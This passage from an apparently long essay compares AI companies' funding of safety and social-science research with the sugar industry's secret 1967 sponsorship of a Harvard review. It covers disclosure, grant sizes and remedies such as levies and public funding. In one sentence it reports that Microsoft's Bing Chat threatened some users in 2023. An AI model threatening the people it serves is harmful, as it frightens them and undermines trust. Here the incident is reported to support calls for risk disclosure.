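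Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can have the same problem. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to much of the problem set. The delay was about a month, compared with 49 years for the sugar review, but during that month readers had no reason to suspect that OpenAI had paid for the test.

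### Philanthropy that depends on AI shares

A researcher can also depend on an AI company's fortunes without receiving a grant from it. In October 2026 Anthropic said it planned to put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Pledges 5% Equity to New Public Benefit Fund*, 2026). Shareholders had not yet approved the plan. The fund could receive another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic will own the fund outright, but said the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political contributions.

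Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and about half of its employees take part in a program that matches the shares they donate. Together with the new fund, these commitments should direct about 20 percent of the company's shares to public benefit.

The amounts could be far larger than those of any programme described above. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent of it would be worth $50 billion, or 250 times the Economic Futures Research Fund. Not all of that would go to safety research, since the plans also include direct help for communities that AI disrupts. But any charity that holds such shares, or relies on donors who do, will have more to give away when the company prospers, even if Anthropic never speaks to the researchers the charity funds. A journal's disclosure form that covers only direct payments from companies would not reveal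 this connection.

### How many academics have company ties

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) counted the financial ties between 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 267 research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The count is out of date because its data end in 2020, before Anthropic was founded and ChatGPT was released.

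People quote very different percentages from this study because many of the 267 professors had not published enough about their funding to be classified. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. That is 52 percent of the professors whose funding is known, but 29 percent of all 267. If the other 118 professors had all taken company money too, the share would be 73 percent, so the true figure is between 29 and 73 percent.

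Of the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015, 33 had enough information to determine whether they had financial ties to a company. All but one of them did, which is 97 percent of the known cases and 65 percent of the whole group. But a tie could be an internship or a doctoral fellowship from many years earlier. Only 19 of the 33, or 58 percent, had received direct funding as faculty or at another point in their careers. The proportion was the same among everyone who worked on AI, at 48 of 83. The companies were evidently paying for AI research in general, and nothing in these figures suggests that they singled out people who wrote about ethics.

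Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies' funding with the tobacco industry's. In 1954 American cigarette makers placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. They also set up a committee to fund independent scientists. By 1986 its successor could claim more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers, though most of the money had gone to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla think this funding had four purposes: to make the industry look responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence what scientists studied, and to find academics who would take its side. They argue that technology companies' funding can serve all four.

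Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to prove that technology companies intend to manipulate research, because nobody has an archive of those companies' internal documents like the one that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. They accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to demonstrate than a death from lung cancer. They also admit that they chose tobacco as their comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because early readers had not taken the conflict of interest seriously.

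One of Abdalla and Abdalla's examples comes from a source with its own conflict of interest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. The source is the Campaign for Accountability, a pressure group with funding from Oracle, which had commercial reasons to hurt Google. Google cited the Oracle funding to question the group's work. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that in doing so, Google accepted that a sponsor's interests can distort research.

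### What company researchers study

AI companies affect safety research through their own researchers as well as through grants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues used an AI model to help identify the papers on safety and reliability, and found 1,178, with 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

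Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. They gave less attention to bias, which university researchers continued to study. Across all generative AI research, the companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50 percent more citations, so their choice of topics has disproportionate influence.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. Papers on these problems made up 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The team split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and by that measure the companies produced 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers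 dealt with how AI systems influence behaviour, and none of them covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

Strauss and his colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but their figures suggest that universities neglect them almost as much. Companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for universities. They also published 24 papers on factual and coding errors, nearly as many as the universities' 28, despite publishing far fewer papers overall. A business has good reason to study errors that annoy its customers, but less reason to publish research on whether its product is addictive. Companies may also have studied some of these risks without publishing the results.

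The analysis covers papers' topics, not their conclusions, so it cannot show whether AI research has the kind of funding effect that appears in nutrition research. It also sorts papers by where their authors worked, so a Stanford paper funded by OpenAI would count as university research.

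## How the warning is applied to AI, and where it fits badly

### More tobacco than sugar

Critics of AI companies seldom mention the 1967 review. They usually compare the companies to tobacco firms, as Abdalla and Abdalla did, and next most often to oil firms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asks readers to match three anonymous pleas for more evidence to their speakers: a cancer doctor talking about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate policy in 1990, and members of Congress talking about AI in 2024. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) also starts from tobacco. It repeats Abdalla and Abdalla's figure that 97 percent of AI ethics faculty have had company ties, but doesn't mention that the figure covers only the 33 professors whose histories they could trace.

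Comparisons between AI and the food industry are looser. The Consumer Federation of America's *Food Industry Excess Offers a Warning on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about food companies that use technology against their customers' interests, not companies that fund research.

The closest link between the Harvard review and AI is the work of Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine. *How powerful interests use science to sway public opinion* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2019) opens with the SRF's payment to Harvard, but it is a general essay about industry and science. She later co-wrote *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which covers AI along with social media and search engines. Its introduction lists the soda industry after car makers, tobacco, asbestos and fossil fuels. O'Connor titled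 her 2026 piece on newly released court documents about Meta's research *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*.

No prominent critic seems to have compared the 1967 review with AI grants at length, although sugar is arguably a closer comparison than tobacco. Tobacco companies hid strong evidence that their product killed people. The SRF paid respected scientists to defend a mainstream view that they probably already held, which is closer to what most critics fear from AI companies' funding.

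### How accurate research can mislead

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies can skew the evidence about their products without committing fraud, by keeping unwelcome findings private, publishing welcome ones, or choosing study designs that make harm hard to detect.

One of their examples resembles the double standard in the 1967 review. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted any result with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10 percent of the time. Studies of Facebook's effect on the 2020 US election used a stricter threshold and corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers called this result not significant,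 though even the corrected p-value would have met the threshold used for well-being. Such corrections are normal when a study tests many outcomes, so the looser threshold is the one that needs justification. The example also concerns a social network, and there is much less comparable evidence about the companies that build AI models.

A company can also mislead people with sound research. Freeborn and O'Connor's *Industrial Distraction* describes how Coca-Cola paid for and promoted studies of exercise once it could no longer plausibly deny that soda contributes to obesity. Some of the money went through the Global Energy Balance Network, which presented itself as an independent research nonprofit. Too little exercise does contribute to obesity, and the studies may have been excellent, but people who kept hearing about exercise had less reason to blame soda. This is industrial distraction,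 in which a company funds accurate research on other questions or causes to draw attention away from its product.

Freeborn and O'Connor use a small probability model to show that good research on one cause can mislead even a perfectly rational person about another. Suppose she thinks it 80 percent likely that a country drinks a lot of soda and, independently, 80 percent likely that it exercises too little. She puts the chance of rising obesity at 10 percent if neither is true, 80 percent if only one is, and 90 percent if both are, which makes rising obesity 83.6 percent likely overall. Good research then persuades her that inactivity matters more than she thought, and she raises the chance to 90 percent for inactivity alone and 95 percent for both causes. If her other estimates stay the same, including the overall 83.6 percent, she must lower the chance for soda alone from 80 to 50 percent.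 She now thinks soda is less dangerous, although she has learned nothing new about it.

The model depends on her overall estimate staying fixed. That is reasonable for obesity, which doctors can measure, but less so for AI, because many of the harms people fear have not happened yet and evidence for one danger can raise her overall estimate.

The 1967 review fits the pattern because it turned attention from sugar to fat. Freeborn and O'Connor add that egg and dairy groups were meanwhile paying for research that blamed sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see distraction in technology research that turns attention from a product's design to its users. Facebook produced a study that attributed political polarisation more to users than to the company's algorithm, and Google, Facebook and Twitter supported research on labels that discourage people from sharing falsehoods.

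Casper and colleagues worry that if lawmakers demand a high standard of proof before they regulate, companies that hold much of the evidence will have a reason to withhold it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues therefore want early rules that make companies look for risks and disclose them. Their matching game is a weaker argument, because it shows only that people who oppose regulation use similar words in different decades, and some of those people may be right. In Willett's judgement, the evidence against sugar in the 1960s was weaker than the evidence against fat.

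### Grants that are too small, and too large

Matias and Epps accuse OpenAI of "grantwashing" with its mental health programme, meaning that it offers small sums for research while withholding the records researchers would need to get an answer. They compare it with Meta, which in 2019 announced $50,000 grants for six scientists to study Instagram and well-being. According to a court ruling that Matias and Epps quote, Meta's leaders were at the same time pressing the company's own researchers to change their work to limit its liability.

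They argue that underfunded studies "inevitably produce inconclusive results", and that the resulting uncertainty helps companies facing lawsuits. "Inevitably" is too strong, because a grant of $100,000 could pay for a decent test of how a chatbot answers distressed users, though not for following thousands of patients for years.

O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will give up by accepting money from Anthropic's $200 million research fund. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans raised a similar concern in the *New York Times* the same month. Farrell (2026) explains in *How should social science think about AI?* that the Trump administration has cut federal money for social science just as OpenAI and Anthropic are promising the field large sums. He, Gopnik and Evans think the companies "are more interested in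 smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell also suspects that executives want help making an unpopular technology acceptable. Matias (2026), who had complained that OpenAI gave too little, recommended the article.

Critics can object to small grants because they can buy a company good publicity, and to large ones because they can influence what a field studies, without contradicting themselves. But a company then can't give any amount without drawing one of these objections, so critics who hold both views need to explain what terms would satisfy them.

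Few people have measured whether sponsorship makes academics less critical of AI. Prochaska (2026), in *Industrial Illusions*, compared two conferences on how people use computers. Google gave $50,000 to one, CHI, and its DeepMind division gave between $5,000 and $10,000 to the other, CSCW. Prochaska had an AI model sort the papers by title and abstract. In 2026 about 13 percent of CHI's papers on AI were critical, compared with 24 percent of CSCW's. The trend since 2023 weakens the case that funding explains this gap, because the critical share nearly doubled at CHI, from 7 percent, and did not change at CSCW. Prochaska calls his numbers very rough, and comparing two conferences with different traditions can't isolate the effect of money.

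### The philosophers' letter and a reply

In 2026 more than 150 philosophers signed an open letter that asked journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry. The signers cited industries that had distorted science to protect themselves. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a reply by a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes none of the industry's money, supports the letter's main request. Funding doesn't make a sound argument unsound, but a philosopher with company funding may avoid some questions or dismiss a strong objection in a few sentences, and readers can't see those choices. The writer objects to some details, such as making authors disclose close personal relationships with company employees.

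The reply's main complaint is that the letter singles out one source of bias. Most philosophical work on AI is already hostile to it, partly because journals publish criticism more readily than praise. Academics also have grievances of their own, since chatbots have disrupted their teaching and may lower their status. And the Mellon Foundation, which dominates humanities funding in the United States, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. The writer thinks this does more to steer research than Google does. (The essay's own funders include the John Templeton Foundation, as the writer discloses.)

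This is a good reason to extend disclosure to every outside funder, as the letter also recommends, but not to stop worrying about companies. Biases cancel out only when they affect the same question, so a surplus of papers on surveillance doesn't make up for a lack of research on a neglected subject such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### Five features of the sugar case

The Sugar Research Foundation set the question for the 1967 review, supplied some of the material, saw drafts, tied payment to publication and kept its role hidden. OpenAI's mental health grants are a useful comparison because critics have judged them so severely.

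| Feature | The 1967 review | OpenAI's mental health grants |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor set the question | Yes. The SRF commissioned a review of papers that found fault with sucrose | Partly. OpenAI suggested nine topics and allowed others, but its own panel chose the winners |
| Sponsor supplied the material | Partly. Hickson sent at least five papers | No. OpenAI kept back records of how people use its products, according to Matias and Epps |
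| Sponsor saw drafts | Yes | Unknown. The call for proposals has no rule on this |
| Sponsor tied pay to publication | Yes. The SRF offered half the fee on acceptance by a journal | Unknown |
| Sponsor stayed hidden | Yes, until 2016 | No. OpenAI announced the programme |

The grants lack two of the five features, since OpenAI neither supplied the material nor hid its role, and they partly share a third. The contracts with recipients would show whether the grants have the other two, and OpenAI could publish a standard version of the contract.

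Boston Magazine's *The Sugar Industry Paid Off Harvard Researchers. Could It Happen Again?* calls the studies in the review "hand-picked by sugar industry officials", which goes beyond what the letters show. Hegsted asked for papers, and he could also find others in any medical library. Only OpenAI holds its usage records, so researchers who study chatbots cannot get them elsewhere. Its refusal to supply material may therefore restrict them more than the articles Hickson sent restricted Hegsted.

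The five features would apply differently to other programmes. OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange supplies data and reviews papers before publication, while the Alignment Project leaves the choice of projects to the UK AI Security Institute. The features also do not cover selective funding, which a sponsor could practise while avoiding all five.

### Where the comparison is weak

AI companies announce much of their research funding, whereas the SRF's payment was not public for 49 years. Critics answer that someone reading a particular paper may never see the announcement. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the business ties of 5 of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them.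 Unlike the SRF's payment, these ties were not secret, so a suspicious reader could have looked them up.

AI companies also publish research on their own products' faults, including the 24 papers on factual and coding errors that Strauss and colleagues counted. Sponsors have funded research with unwelcome results before. Dairy companies paid for the study in which Hegsted's group reported findings unfavorable to butter. But outsiders can't tell how much research AI companies leave unpublished. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors give the example of a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Hate speech was already declining everywhere after a peak during the 2020 protests, and Bak-Coleman's group knows of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed.

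Research can make an AI model safer, and a safer model is easier to sell. A commenter in *ceselder's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if tobacco companies could make cigarettes harmless, they would want to, because it would win over people put off by the danger. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page likewise says that the company uses its research on how AI affects people to improve its products.

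This differs from the 1967 review, but not from everything the sugar industry paid for. The SRF's dental programme looked for ways to prevent tooth decay without anyone eating less sugar, and some of that work may have helped people. The problem arises when a harm has no profitable cure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice the damage to workers' lungs but did not disclose it. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a finding that people would be better off using its model for fewer hours a day.

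Scientists in the 1960s could buy sugar and feed it to rats or volunteers without the SRF's permission. Research on the most advanced AI models often needs the company's cooperation, so some contact with the industry is unavoidable. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this makes the problem worse than in other industries, and compare it to a world where only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Crockett (2026) recommends in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* that social scientists use open-source models with transparent documentation. They could then do some research without relying on the companies, but these models would not show them how people use ChatGPT or Claude. Anthropic has released a dataset to help outsiders study the use of Claude, though it decided what to include.

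Unlike the sugar industry, AI companies might gain by warning that their product could kill everyone. Hiscott suggests, as a cynical interpretation, that executives who stress the dangers present themselves as the only people able to handle them, so that regulators rely on the companies for guidance. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* adds that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, which would make it a form of industrial distraction. AlgorithmWatch also treats the catastrophe as closer to science fiction than to fact, but that is a separate claim, because a company can profit from a true warning.

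Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use charity to do the most good, predicts a different bias, in which Anthropic's wealthy staff fund groups that test its models and neglect groups that want the company to slow down or stop. Both accounts could be right, since a donor may fund warnings about AI without funding a campaign against their own employer.

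Unusually, the writer says what would settle the matter. If the fear is justified, the writer expects that within five years Anthropic shares will supply more than 40 percent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. If most of the money comes from outside the industry, and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic, the writer will admit to being wrong.

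### What each remedy would fix

With disclosure, doctors in 1967 would have known that a sugar trade body had paid for the review they were reading, but disclosure would not have changed who got the money or what they studied. Disclosing a grant can also drive away the people a scientist most needs to interview. Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame technology companies for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money.

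Once readers know who paid for a study, they can discount it. In *Historical expose on sugar industry funding research has relevant lessons*, Glantz, one of Kearns's co-authors, recommends "extreme skepticism" towards research that could hurt its sponsor's profits. Discounting can work even against selective funding. In the earlier example of ten honest researchers and fifteen reviews, a reader who ignores the five sponsored reviews recovers the true even split. But discounting can't replace studies that nobody carried out. With AI, readers may also struggle to know which way to correct, because a sponsor might prefer either a reassuring result or an alarming one. And a reader who ignores every company paper on AI safety loses much of what is known about it.

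Arm's-length funding directly addresses selective funding and distraction, because the company no longer picks the topics or the researchers. But the company can still stop paying, so an independent body that hopes for another donation has some reason not to annoy it, even if nobody mentions this.

A fixed levy would remove that worry if the law required it. Matias and Epps, taking up an idea of Alondra Nelson's, want AI companies to commit 3 to 5 percent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. That is $30 million to $50 million a year for each $1 billion of research spending, or 15 to 25 times the size of OpenAI's whole mental health programme. The proposal is modelled on the Human Genome Project, which from 1990 set aside the same share for ethical, legal and social questions. Matias and Epps say this worked at least when the researchers were free to challenge the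 genomics establishment. But the project's leaders were dividing up mostly public money, whereas a company would be paying for criticism out of its own funds. If its pledge were voluntary, it could cut the budget after a bad year or a hostile report.

Farrell, Gopnik and Evans want social science to start again from the public interest, which would need money that doesn't come from AI companies. Public grants would let researchers ask questions that no company wants answered. But governments have their own preferences, and the American cuts show that public money can disappear too. Companies can also influence the officials who award public grants. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found former policymakers advising or working for large AI companies. The team points to binding rules on dealings between government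 and industry as one defence.

None of this money would give researchers access to the records that companies keep private. To address this, Hiscott proposes that governments require developers to register their models, document risky behaviour and monitor the effects after release. She considers these requirements far less burdensome than limits on what companies may build. Without such rules, even a researcher funded entirely by public grants would need a company's permission to study how people use its models.
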